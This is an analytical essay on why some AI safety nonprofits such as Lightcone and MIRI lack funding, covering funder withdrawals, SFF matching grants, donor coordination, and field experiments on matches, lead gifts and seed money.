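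In replies to critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dustin Moskovitz explained why Good Ventures stopped funding whole categories of work. He said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than capital, and every grant could bring arguments or bad publicity for him to deal with. In 2019, for instance, his foundation gave money to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, although the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for the man.

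He had first tried to make narrower cuts. But he couldn't get to know every grantee, his first impression of a grant didn't predict how much trouble it would cause, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff. He decided he would rather leave some valuable work unfunded. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, the average of possible results weighted by their probability).

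One reader suggested giving a large sum to an independent organisation that could make the unpopular grants. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him for them anyway.

If a funder's attention is scarce, ruling out a whole category of groups saves more of it than checking each group separately. But this excludes good groups along with bad ones, so other donors may find unusually good opportunities in that category. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told readers to expect the opportunities left for other funders to look stronger than before.

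Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on work that its leaders felt "more bought in" on, and Moskovitz said it cut areas where conviction was low and the potential for pain was greatest. Low conviction is partly a judgement of merit, so the withdrawal was weak evidence against the work in those areas, even if nobody at Good Ventures had assessed the individual groups.

Other donors have replaced some of the lost funding. In a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a staff member at the research group Rethink Priorities reported that The Navigation Fund, another foundation, had promised to support the group's insect welfare work through 2026. The group had found some replacement money for its digital sentience research but no long-term commitments, and much of its work on wild animals had no secure funding.

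### Did Open Philanthropy judge Lightcone?

Lightcone told donors in its first appeal that its historical funders still thought well of it and had stopped funding it for mostly unrelated reasons. Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had been evaluating Lightcone, confirmed part of this and qualified the rest in a reply to the appeal.

Rose wrote that because Good Ventures had stopped funding the area, Open Philanthropy "didn't reach a decision on whether & how much to continue funding Lightcone". He didn't know what it would have decided. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety and would probably remain so for some years. He thought readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably see it as one of their best options, but he had no strong view on its other projects, which include Lighthaven.

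Open Philanthropy didn't reject LessWrong on its merits in 2024, but it didn't approve another grant either. A donor who concludes from the appeal that Open Philanthropy would have funded LessWrong if it could is inferring more than Rose said.

Open Philanthropy made its exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work in 2023, a year before Good Ventures withdrew, so the withdrawal can't explain why that support ended. In the same forum discussion as Moskovitz, Habryka said that after about six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it wasn't interested in any project except LessWrong. He said it hadn't asked how much money the other projects needed, and his best guess was that it had never seriously considered them.

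If he is right, "judged and declined" overstates how carefully Open Philanthropy considered the decision. A grantmaker with little time may reject a proposal after a quick look, and the applicant can't easily tell this from a considered refusal. The Center for AI Policy had a similar problem when eight funders and donors turned it down, some of them relying on third-party accounts.

Open Philanthropy might also have helped Lightcone find money elsewhere. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy reported that it had begun to work at scale with donors other than Good Ventures, with "a surprising degree of early success". Berger said in the forum discussion that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting the abandoned areas if a new funder wanted to. Yet in late 2025 Lightcone still believed that it was on some kind of blacklist for recommendations. The two accounts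 could both be true if no new funder had asked about Lightcone. Habryka had predicted in 2024 that a new donor wouldn't help much, because staff would keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation.

### Why SFF pays only part

Lightcone very roughly estimated that FTX's charitable fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF each provided about a third of its funding in 2022. It lost two thirds of that money when FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. Lightcone expected to lose half of the remaining third as well, which would leave it with about a sixth of its earlier funding.

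That last loss comes from the settlement with FTX's estate. Tallinn is withholding half of each SFF grant until he has recovered $1.29 million of the $1.7 million that he and an associated organisation advanced, so SFF has to recommend $2.58 million before the withholding ends. Lightcone said it would be very close to that point if its second appeal reached the full target.

The other limit is SFF's conflict-of-interest rule. Evaluators can't recommend money for an applicant they are friends with, and Lightcone knows many people in the field. Lightcone says the rule has excluded about half of the evaluators in past rounds.

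Suppose that 12 evaluators would each have recommended $100,000 for Lightcone, or $1.2 million in total. If six of them must recuse themselves, the recommendation falls to $600,000, and Tallinn pays $300,000 of it. Lightcone would get a quarter of what the full panel would have recommended. This is close to the worst case, because the remaining evaluators can see that nobody else is paying and may recommend more to make up for it.

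Neither limit reflects badly on Lightcone's work. The conflict rule makes SFF's support more informative, because the people who recommend Lightcone aren't its friends. But the money advanced for the settlement did benefit Lightcone, which would otherwise have had to find it elsewhere. Counting the withheld grants as lost funding while ignoring the advance would exaggerate how badly SFF's donors have treated Lightcone.

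Forethought also had part of its costs covered. Two of the largest funders were recommending it to other donors, so its funding gap doesn't show that funders were unable to support it.

### The funders Lightcone hadn't asked

When Lightcone published its first appeal, it had never applied to LTFF or EAIF. Habryka spent 10–20% of his time as an LTFF fund manager, and Lightcone thought the conflict of interest would make its application too awkward to evaluate. Lightcone was confident that both funds would otherwise have judged it favourably.

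Organisations often make such claims, and donors can rarely check them. Donors can partly check this one because EAIF gave Lightcone a grant about half a year later. Habryka was still managing grants for LTFF at the time, so the conflict hadn't ruled out support from EAIF, LTFF's sister fund. Part of the $3 million gap in the first appeal existed only because Lightcone hadn't asked EAIF for money sooner.

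But EAIF was changing its leadership, and Lightcone expected the new managers to worry more about being associated with it. Within about a year, EAIF had gone from a fund Lightcone didn't apply to, to one that supported it, to one that would probably turn it down.

New sources of AI safety money have often not helped Lightcone. For example, Lightcone said that programmes run by AI companies and by ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, could fund research directly, but not the forums, venues and other infrastructure that researchers use.

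Some large funders do support infrastructure, however. Coefficient spends heavily on training people and starting organisations, and SFF has supported Lightcone for years. But most of the programmes open to infrastructure are closed to Lightcone for other reasons.

### Advocacy and political work

American tax law divides nonprofits that work on policy into two main types. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it can't support or oppose candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying. Under a test that charities can choose to use, one that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of that on lobbying. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work if that isn't its main activity, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

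Private foundations face stricter lobbying rules than ordinary charities. They pay a penalty tax if they earmark money for lobbying, so they tend to give general support to charities or avoid lobbying groups altogether. A rich person can give to a 501(c)(4) but loses the deduction, which may be worth a third of the gift or more. Many small donors lose little or nothing because they don't itemise deductions. Small donors therefore have an advantage in funding political work that they don't have in funding research.

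The law explains only part of the shortage. Vael Gates's roundup of grassroots groups described large funders as neglecting both legal types, although foundations can easily give to the charities. The funders that turned down the Center for AI Policy mostly did so not for legal reasons but because they preferred other projects or doubted that politics was an effective route.

Politics also brings the kind of trouble that Moskovitz wanted to limit. He named anxiety about retribution for his national political work as one of the burdens of giving, but he was willing to bear it because he was convinced that the work mattered. He may therefore fund political work, but only if it persuades him personally, and a small group has little chance of getting his attention.

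Good Ventures' limits also depended on a group's politics, so a left-leaning and a right-leaning group with the same legal form and equally good plans could have had very different chances of a grant. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of grants for right-of-centre AI policy, which implies that it had been ruling some out.

### Are uncovered groups simply worse?

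The explanations so far suggest that good groups lack funding for reasons unrelated to their quality. A simpler possibility is that large funders have already funded the best work available, and the groups that appeal to the public would achieve less with each additional dollar. This can be true even of a group whose past work was excellent.

Much of Lightcone's evidence concerns the past. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people doing promising work on catastrophic risks, and asked what had influenced them. Weighting the answers by the expected value of each person's work, it estimated what several organisations had spent per unit of impact:

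| Organisation | Cost per unit of impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC (summer programme for mathematically talented students) | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

LessWrong did very well in the survey. Rose thought the method broadly made sense but was rough. People who had benefited from these organisations were more likely to be surveyed, and the survey was bad at detecting harm. It also measured average results. If LessWrong's first $300,000 produced nearly all of its impact, the average would still look good long after extra money had stopped helping.

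Rose suspected that LessWrong might keep much of its value if Lightcone spent less on it, because users write most of the site's content. He guessed that Lightcone's returns diminish faster than those of many other grantees, "perhaps by something like 3x-10x", though he called this a very made-up number. He was also sceptical of some projects on Lightcone's wish list. But he noted that its staff had taken large pay cuts and had little slack, and that careful design can improve online discussion.

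A simple model shows how much this guess matters. The model assumes that the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/Bˢ, where B is the group's budget and s measures how fast returns fall. If s is 0.2 for an ordinary group, Rose's range for Lightcone is 0.6 to 2. The table uses the three sums in Lightcone's second appeal and gives the value of the next dollar relative to its value at $2 million. The model and the 0.2 are illustrative and don't come from Rose.

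| Raised from donors | Ordinary group | Lightcone, 3 times steeper | Lightcone, 10 times steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4M | 1.07 | 1.24 | 2.04 |
| $2M | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $3M | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

If Rose's higher figure is right, an extra dollar does less than half as much good when Lightcone is at $3 million as when it is at $2 million. By the same figure, a dollar that stops Lightcone from shrinking to $1.4 million does about twice as much good as a dollar at $2 million. Rapidly falling returns are therefore a good reason to refuse an expansion request, but not to let an organisation be cut back.

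Lightcone's threat to close below $1.4 million makes the early money even more important, because without it donors could lose the whole organisation. The model doesn't show whether Lightcone is a better choice than other groups at any of these budgets, so a donor has to compare the groups directly.

One reader of the first appeal called LessWrong a clear success but an "unclear user of the marginal dollar", and feared that new features were cluttering the site, but became more optimistic after Habryka explained the work. In another donor's example, which used invented numbers, Lightcone makes each of ten kinds of AI safety work 20% better, so supporting it is worth twice as much as supporting average work. But if good policy work is worth five times the average, a donor should still choose policy. On this view, Lightcone can be neglected and better than most of the field without being the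 best place for the next donation.

Samin (2025) was much harsher in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, a LessWrong post now titled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. Mikhail Samin had donated to Lightcone and somewhat regretted it. He objected that Lighthaven would consider hosting recruitment events for AI companies at a higher price, when many donors had paid for the venue to help protect humanity from those companies' products. He also said that Habryka had refused to promise not to use information from a private conversation against the people it concerned. He thought LessWrong cost far more than it needed to, but said he didn't hold this view strongly.

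Habryka replied that many of the claims were false. He said the price for such an event might be three or four times the normal price, high enough to cost the company more than it gained. He had treated the information as sensitive and objected only to a sweeping promise that Samin requested after telling him. He put the minimum cost of running LessWrong at about $300,000 a year.

That last figure gives some support to both sides. Lightcone has said it spends more than $1 million a year on LessWrong, so at least $700,000 a year goes on things the site could survive without for a while, such as new development and more careful moderation. These may be worth the money, but returns probably fall fastest there.

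Most of Samin's objections, however, are about trust, and more efficient spending wouldn't resolve them. Donors who agree with him would want to give Lightcone less, no matter how short of money it was. Readers mostly rejected the post, voting its score down to −60, but many of them like the site enough to spend time on it. Samin also has an interest of his own, because he runs two small AI safety nonprofits that also ask the public for donations. That is a reason to check his claims, though it doesn't make them false.

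The claim that groups left to public donors are worse is most convincing where funders evaluated them carefully. If several well-informed grantmakers study a group separately and all decline, its next dollar probably does less good than the alternatives. The claim is much weaker for LessWrong, because the largest funder stopped before deciding and SFF's independent evaluators, who are asked to judge the next dollar rather than the average one, kept recommending money. Rose's doubts remain a good reason for caution about Lightcone's plans to expand.

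### How fixed are the limits?

Moskovitz gave to MIRI in early 2026, less than two years after Good Ventures withdrew. MIRI is at least as close to the rationality community as Lightcone is. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also started LessWrong and wrote many of the essays that the community formed around. The gift suggests that Moskovitz's 2024 comments were not a permanent ban on funding such groups.

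He may have changed his mind as circumstances changed. Good Ventures had already loosened its limits in October 2025, when it became open again to funding research on the moral status of AI systems, some work on the long-term future, and more right-of-centre policy work. Berger said he didn't consider this a huge change, because Open Philanthropy could by then refer many such opportunities to other donors.

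The gift may also fit Moskovitz's original policy. MIRI now spends its money on public communication and governance, not community building, so the category that excluded Lightcone may never have covered MIRI. Moskovitz had also said he didn't want to answer for grants that others chose and he didn't believe in, and a gift he chose himself avoids that problem. MIRI thanked him by name and didn't mention Good Ventures, which would make sense if he gave as an individual, but MIRI didn't say where the money came from.

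Lightcone might be next to receive funding if Moskovitz has warmed to the rationality community, but its position hasn't changed if he supports MIRI's campaign and still dislikes the community. In December 2025, two months after Good Ventures loosened its limits, Lightcone still expected to depend on individual donors throughout 2026.

In either case, the limit was one person's preference, which he could revise without changing any law or persuading a committee. That makes it less fixed than the rules on lobbying by foundations, but not much easier to plan around. MIRI had more than a year's money while it waited for a large donor to take an interest. Lightcone had less than a month's, so a change of mind two years later could have come too late.

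### Who appeals and who doesn't

Everything so far concerns organisations that asked the public for money. Many don't, and they differ from the ones that do.

A group with one large grant has little reason to appeal for donations. One example is Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they have harmful aims. Open Philanthropy once gave it $10.7 million for 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year, roughly what MIRI spent in 2025. Stan reported that by September 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, nearly three times what the four appeals of late 2025 sought in total. Someone who learned about the field only from appeals would not see grants like this, and would think a shortage of money was normal.

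At the other extreme, some groups close or drop a project without asking the public for money. They may have too few readers for an appeal to work, or may not want to publicise that funders have turned them down. Such cases are hard to find, but Habryka described one at Lightcone. He largely stopped developing Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help new donors support important causes, in substantial part because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. The public had no chance to fill that gap before the work wound down. Public appeals don't show cases like this, or projects that nobody started because they expected to be refused.

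These omissions affect an estimate of unmet demand in different ways. In a hypothetical field of 20 organisations, twelve have all the money they need and publish no appeal. Five publish appeals for $1 million each. The other three close without publishing an appeal because each lacks $500,000.

| | According to the appeals | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations short of money | 5 of 5 | 8 of 20 |
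| Total shortage | $5M | $6.5M |

Leaving out the well-funded groups that made no appeal raises the apparent share of organisations in need from 40% to 100%, but it doesn't change the estimated total shortfall, because those groups have enough money. That total is $1.5 million too low because it omits the three groups that closed without appealing. An estimate based on appeals can therefore exaggerate how common shortages are and understate how much money is missing.

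The example assumes that every published gap is a real need. If funders had good reasons to decline two of the five groups that appealed, the real total would be $4.5 million, and the appeals would have overstated it. The appeals could also understate the total, since some of the well-funded groups probably have useful projects that their large grant doesn't cover and that they never mention in public.

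An audience also makes a public appeal more worthwhile. Lightcone could put a progress bar for its appeal on the front page of LessWrong, where the people most likely to donate would see it. MIRI had a bestselling book and decades of past supporters. A two-person group doing equally good work has no such audience, and may decide that writing an appeal would waste weeks. Published appeals therefore overrepresent well-known organisations and miss much of the need among little-known groups.

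## How does the presentation of a gap affect what donors give?

An appeal reaches small donors, rich donors and foundations at the same time, and the good each gift does depends partly on what everyone else gives. Organisations know this when they choose a target, a deadline and a way of describing their finances, and the same shortage can bring in quite different sums depending on those choices.

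Even the label on a budget line can affect donations. One reader of Lightcone's first appeal gave $500 and said they had held back partly because they thought most of the money would support Lighthaven rather than LessWrong, the project they valued. Lightcone's staff replied that most of the ordinary shortfall came from LessWrong and other projects. Another reader had made the same mistake because a line marked "Expected Income" covered only the venue's income. Habryka changed the label, and a donor in the discussion doubled their gift, although the amount Lightcone needed had not changed.

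### Reasons to overstate or understate

An organisation may state a high figure in the hope that it will act as an anchor, a number that shifts people's sense of a normal gift. A $5,000 gift looks modest next to a $6 million target. A larger shortage also sounds more urgent. And an organisation that expects funders to pay only part of a gap has a reason to report a larger one. If a foundation usually covers half, a group that wants $1 million from it will do better to report a gap of $2 million.

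But a high target is easier to miss, and missing it publicly can hurt the organisation. Staff may start looking for other jobs, and funders may conclude that nobody else wants the work. Clients planning conferences months ahead may avoid Lightcone's venue if Lightcone might have to sell it. A very large gap can also make small gifts feel pointless. An organisation may therefore ask for less than it could use so that it can announce a success.

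The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also gives applicants a reason not to exaggerate how much they can raise. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the boost its algorithm gives for accepting a match depends on how much of the match an applicant is likely to claim, so an applicant gains less by promising to raise far more than it plausibly can.

Setting several targets can relieve this tension. Lightcone's three figures gave cautious donors a reason to help prevent closure and gave enthusiastic donors a reason to keep giving after that. Tiers also make complete failure less likely, because most totals will reach one of them. Apart Research missed its full target in 2025 but could still say it had enough money for the rest of the year. A stretch target like MIRI's helps when an appeal goes well and donors might otherwise stop at the main goal.

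A closure warning makes a gift look more valuable than any other way of presenting a gap does, because it ties a fairly modest sum to the survival of the whole organisation. But it becomes less effective with repetition. Lightcone has warned of closure twice and survived both times, so a third warning might persuade fewer people even if the danger were greater.

Deadlines are partly choices, though they can look like external constraints. SFF lets applicants choose whether a match expires at the end of December, March, June or September, and advises them that an earlier date creates more urgency but leaves less time to raise money. AI Safety Camp's match ran until March, while MIRI's ended with the tax year.

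Lightcone also offers recognition for donations above set amounts. Donors get a T-shirt for giving more than $1,000, a plaque on its campus for more than $2,000, and a named room or gazebo for more than $20,000. The plaque gives someone planning to donate $1,800 a small reason to give more.

### The small donor's problem

The Harbour Institute, the hypothetical nonprofit that needs $250,000 to survive, has raised $240,000 by the last evening of its appeal. Ana has $10,000 to give to either Harbour or her second-choice charity. She thinks keeping Harbour open would do as much good as a $100,000 gift to the other charity.

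A rich donor is also following the appeal, and if Ana gives nothing, he may supply the last $10,000. If he would, her gift only saves him that money, which he would spend on other projects. Ana thinks those projects do half as much good per dollar as her second choice, so she values the saving at $5,000. The table shows what her gift to Harbour is worth on average, measured in dollars given to her second choice.

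| Chance that the rich donor would have paid | Value of Ana's $10,000 to Harbour |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $52,500 |
| 90% | $14,500 |
| 99% | $5,950 |

Ana should choose Harbour unless she is more than about 95% sure of a rescue, in which case her money does more good at her second choice.

Most donors have to decide with less information. A week earlier, Ana might have thought there was only a 10% chance that Harbour would end up with a shortfall her $10,000 could cover. Suppose that in every other case her gift does half as much good as it would at her second choice, because it replaces someone else's money or goes into reserves. She should then choose Harbour only if she thinks the chance of a rescue is below about 47%.

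Giving less doesn't avoid the problem. A $500 gift is one twentieth as likely to decide whether Harbour survives, but Ana also gives up only one twentieth as much elsewhere. The chance of rescue at which she should switch rises only slightly, to about 50%.

The Lightcone donor who gave $500 expected that large donors would "probably step in to prevent bankruptcy". They saw that this called into question the value of smaller gifts like their own, but gave anyway. The outside observer who guessed that MIRI might have backup funders reasoned similarly.

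The reader who asked whether rich Anthropic employees might soon fund Lightcone thought that possibility made donations more important, because it would be sad to let Lightcone die "just before the cavalry arrives". Ana's gift is less necessary if another donor would step in this winter, but more valuable if that donor can't help until next year, because Harbour has to survive until then. If no such donors were coming, the reader still wanted to keep Lightcone open, but also to start planning a forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund.

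Donors can avoid guessing by following a rule. The donor who gave $3,000 to Lightcone's first appeal tried to choose an amount that would leave Lightcone reasonably well funded, at least for LessWrong, if every user of the site did the same. Someone who follows this rule pays a fair share whether or not their gift is decisive, but the rule works only if enough others follow it too.

Ana can't learn from an appeal how likely another donor is to cover the shortfall. The organisation may not know, and if it does have a rich donor in reserve, saying so would discourage others from giving.

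### Why large funders wait for each other

Large funders have the same problem with more money at stake. GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health, gave an example in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). Two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to pay for all of a charity's "room for more funding", the amount it could use well. If either learns that the other will pay, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait.

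A numerical example shows how this can go wrong. Two foundations, North and South, each have $400,000 to spend, and both want Harbour to get the $400,000 it needs to expand. Each believes a dollar to its own second choice does 60% as much good as a dollar to Harbour, and sees no value in the other's second choice.

| Who pays Harbour | Value to North | Value to South |
|---|---|---|
| North pays everything | $400,000 | $640,000 |
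| South pays everything | $640,000 | $400,000 |
| Each pays half | $520,000 | $520,000 |
| Nobody pays | $240,000 | $240,000 |

Each foundation would prefer the other to pay, but would rather pay alone than see Harbour get nothing. Each may therefore wait for the other. A closure date can end the standoff because both then know when further waiting would risk Harbour closing. Harbour's expansion has no such date, so it could remain unfunded for years even though both foundations want it.

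GiveWell thought that Alice and Bob should be honest with each other and pay half each. It also faced a real case with Good Ventures, which was giving GiveWell's top charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until January and topped up each charity to its target, an individual's choice between those charities would have made no difference, because Good Ventures would have adjusted its grants to cancel it out. Good Ventures therefore committed its money before giving season began.

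GiveWell was also wary of publishing frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors might use them to cancel out each other's gifts. It planned to post an update only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum, the point beyond which extra money would do much less good. AI safety groups usually show a running total, which helps donors avoid overfunding a group but also makes it easier to wait for someone else to give.

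A harder case involved SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. A donor told GiveWell privately that they planned to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million in total, while the donor favoured a maximum of $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the planned gift toward its $6.3 million limit, it would have recommended $1 million less from other people, and SCI would still have received about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, partly so that donors would keep telling it their plans.

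GiveWell set that target honestly and explained how it chose it. But half a million dollars of the target came from a compromise between funders, not from a change in SCI's needs. A charity can make the same kind of adjustment to its published gap without explaining it.

GiveWell later recommended that Good Ventures fund 50% of its top charities' total room for more funding, as Good Ventures' "fair share". According to *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, the reasoning was that if Good Ventures promised to fund everything, other donors might move their money to causes that they alone cared about. The essay objects that Good Ventures was much larger than the other donors and had no need to treat them as opponents before they had moved any money. *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 3* adds that splitting makes sense only under very pessimistic assumptions about donors'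 ability to cooperate, which nobody seemed to have tested seriously.

An AI safety funder with a similar policy will leave part of a group's budget unpaid even if it thinks the whole budget is worth funding. The group then has a real gap and has to appeal for the rest, but the gap exists because the funder wanted other people to contribute. Publishing the policy would help donors, who might otherwise think the funder had doubts about the group.

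### What a match adds

How much a matching grant adds to a donor's gift depends on what the large funder would otherwise have done with the money, even though the match makes every dollar seem to bring in more from someone else.

In an example from SFF, the Beta Institute asks for its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant. It then asks SFF to match up to $50,000 of outside gifts, at two dollars for each dollar raised. If SFF recommends $100,000, Beta gets $35,000 outright and has to raise $32,500 from others to claim the remaining $65,000. It can claim part of the match without raising the full amount if it is owed at least $10,000 in matching funds for the quarter.

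A gift can count towards an SFF match even if the match didn't cause it. The donor may have promised the money before SFF announced the match, or may never have heard of the match. The organisation only has to receive the gift between the announcement and the deadline. Organisations can choose to exclude a regular large donor if they want the match to bring in new supporters.

#### MIRI and Lightcone

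Under MIRI's one-to-one match, another $1,000 gift would bring MIRI $2,000 if donations were going to end below $1.6 million, but only $1,000 if they were going to pass that figure anyway.

Donations passed the matching limit by about $202,000. Any one donor who gave less than that could have given nothing, and MIRI would still have received the whole match if everyone else had given the same amount. Donors couldn't know this at the time.

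Lightcone's match was smaller but more dependable. The known total of Lightcone's second appeal is far below the match's $2.6 million limit, so each eligible dollar probably brought in another 12.5 cents. MIRI's match was still worth more to a donor who thought MIRI had more than a 12.5% chance of falling short of $1.6 million. At a 30% chance, an extra dollar to MIRI would bring in an average of 30 cents in matching funds.

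#### Unclaimed money

A part-time SFF worker explained during MIRI's appeal that any unclaimed part of the match would go back to Jaan Tallinn. They also guessed that if MIRI hadn't asked for a match, SFF would have given it less, "but not a lot less". SFF may have wanted to give MIRI about $1.6 million anyway, but once it made the grant a match, donors decided how much of it MIRI received.

But Tallinn could have spent the unclaimed money on other AI safety groups, either immediately or in a later round. SFF sets no fixed total for a round, and its funders can give more if the applications are good. A match therefore moves money from Tallinn's next-best use to MIRI. If a donor thinks that use would do 80% as much good as MIRI, a matched dollar produces $1.20 worth of good, including the donor's own dollar, instead of the apparent $2. If the donor thinks Tallinn's other grants would do more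 good than MIRI, the match is a reason to give less.

SFF's algorithm rewards applicants for the new money that a match should attract. It estimates how much good a grant would do alone and how much it would do with the outside gifts attributed to the match, then raises the organisation's priority in proportion to the difference. Applicants who ask for a low matching rate get a larger boost, because they must raise more outside money for each dollar from SFF. The boost makes sense only if the match causes the outside gifts, and economists have tested whether matches do this.

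### Do matches and lead gifts work?

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment on 50,083 past donors to a liberal American nonprofit. In August 2005, all of them received the same four-page letter asking for money, but a randomly chosen two thirds also learned that a fellow member would match every dollar they gave with one, two or three dollars.

The match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%. Revenue per letter rose by 19%, from $0.81 to $0.97, not counting the matching money. A more generous match made no clear difference, since revenue per letter was $0.94 with a one-to-one match, $1.03 with two-to-one and $0.94 with three-to-one. Karlan and List also varied the match's upper limit and the letter's example gift, and neither had a meaningful effect. That is some evidence against anchoring, although the example amounts started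 at a donor's highest past gift and went only 50% higher.

By these figures, about 84% of the money given in response to the matching letters would have come without a match. If the same were true of MIRI, only about $250,000 of its $1.6 million in matched donations would have been new money. MIRI's actual share of new money could be much higher or lower. Even within this experiment, the match raised revenue by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush and had almost no effect in the others.

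Lightcone's low match rate is a greater concern. In *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors to a charity and tested a one-to-one match against one that added a dollar for every three donated. They found only weak evidence that either match increased giving. Across the full sample, giving rose only after the match deadline had passed, though matching worked better on the charity's active supporters. A match below one-to-one could even reduce giving when the letter suggested a gift as high as $75. Lightcone's match added a dollar for every eight donated, so it may have attracted few extra gifts.

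#### Announcing a large gift without a match

Part of a match's effect may come from the news that somebody has offered a large sum. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, tested the effect of that news separately with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich. In June 2006 the opera house wrote to 14,000 customers, asking them to support music projects for disadvantaged children. Huck and Rasul compared four versions of the letter. Three mentioned a donor offering €60,000, either as an outright gift or as a match.

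| What the letter announced | Average gift | Average received, with match |
|---|---|---|
| No large donor | €74 | €74 |
| An outright gift of €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| 50 cents for each euro given | €101 | €151 |
| One euro for each euro given | €92 | €185 |

Donors gave most when the letter announced the €60,000 as an outright gift. Matching increased the amount the project received per gift, but people gave less of their own money than when the gift was outright. The last column also makes matching look better than it was, because it leaves out the €60,000 that the project received from the outright gift regardless of other donations. The share of people who gave was between 3.5% and 4.2% for every letter, with no significant differences.

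Rondeau and List, in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, also found in a field experiment that announcing a large unconditional gift increased donations but a match did not. In later work, Huck and Rasul again concluded that a charity should just announce the gift if the large donor will allow it. If the donor insists on a match, the charity can apply it only to larger gifts. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* summarises this research and reports an exception in Kyrgyzstan, where matching increased giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people, apparently because poor donors respond much more to the price of giving.

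The large donor's name can also matter. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List studied a match that the Gates Foundation offered to TechnoServe, an anti-poverty charity, and concluded that it worked mainly by signalling that TechnoServe was good. SFF's matches could send a similar signal to people who know SFF. An outright grant could too, so this isn't a reason to prefer matching.

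#### Starting near the goal

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested how donors respond to money that a campaign has already raised. They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a new university research centre that wanted to buy several $3,000 computers. They told each household that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price of one computer, with 1,000 households receiving each version.

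| Share already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

The households that saw the smallest remaining gap gave more than five times as much as those that saw the largest. This counts against the idea that an organisation can raise more by reporting a bigger shortage. The experiment doesn't show whether households responded to the small gap or to the evidence that others supported the project, since the two changed together.

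Half of the households also read that the centre would return their money if it couldn't buy the computer. The refund offer increased total gifts by about 21%, mostly because people gave larger amounts. A refund might be even more attractive when an organisation says it could close, because donors would not have to worry about paying for its last few weeks.

These results raise the question of whether SFF's $1.6 million would have helped MIRI more as an outright gift than as a match. MIRI could have counted an outright gift from the first day and started at 27% of its target. With the match, it had reached only 9% about a week before the deadline. A higher starting total might have led more people to give early, but MIRI could no longer have warned donors that it would forfeit matching funds if they gave too little.

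Nobody has run these experiments on AI safety donors. The average gift in the studies was usually less than $100, and Karlan and List excluded people who had previously given more than $1,000, whereas MIRI's donors gave about $5,000 each on average. The closest comparison may be *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List), which studied more than 5,000 wealthy donors to a university. Signs of quality influenced these donors' gifts, while the price of giving mattered little. They often took longer to respond than small donors do. For donors like these, an outside assessment of an organisation's work may be more persuasive than a match with a deadline.

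### When a grant reduces fundraising

An organisation that gets a large grant may stop asking other donors for money, which can also cause displacement. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, separated this effect from donors' own reactions to a grant, using the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. They used statistical methods designed to exclude the effects of events, such as natural disasters, that increase both grants and donations. Most of the charities provided social services such as housing, food or job training.

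They estimated that each $1,000 of government grants reduced private donations by $727. The drop seemed to come from charities cutting their fundraising spending by $137, which lost them $772 in donations. Donors' knowledge of the grant, if anything, increased giving by $45. Counting the saving on fundraising, a charity ended up $410 better off for each $1,000 it received.

MIRI's break from fundraising after it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 fits this pattern. Its supporters had less reason to give in those years even if they liked its work as much as before, and many returned when it asked again. Small donations may therefore fall after a large grant only because the organisation stopped asking for them. The exact figures may not apply to AI safety, since donors could interpret a foundation's grant differently from a government's.

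Andreoni and Payne suggested that governments could limit the problem by requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. SFF's programme is a private version of this idea. Even if a match makes each letter or post only slightly more effective, it may raise money by forcing an organisation to keep fundraising when it would rather stop.

### What a donor can check

Donors can check an appeal's account of the past fairly well. American charities file tax returns that show their donations, grants and fundraising costs, although Andreoni and Payne point out that these may become public too late for someone deciding whether to give. The most recent cash balance is often available only from the organisation itself. Donors who have that figure can divide it by monthly spending to work out the runway.

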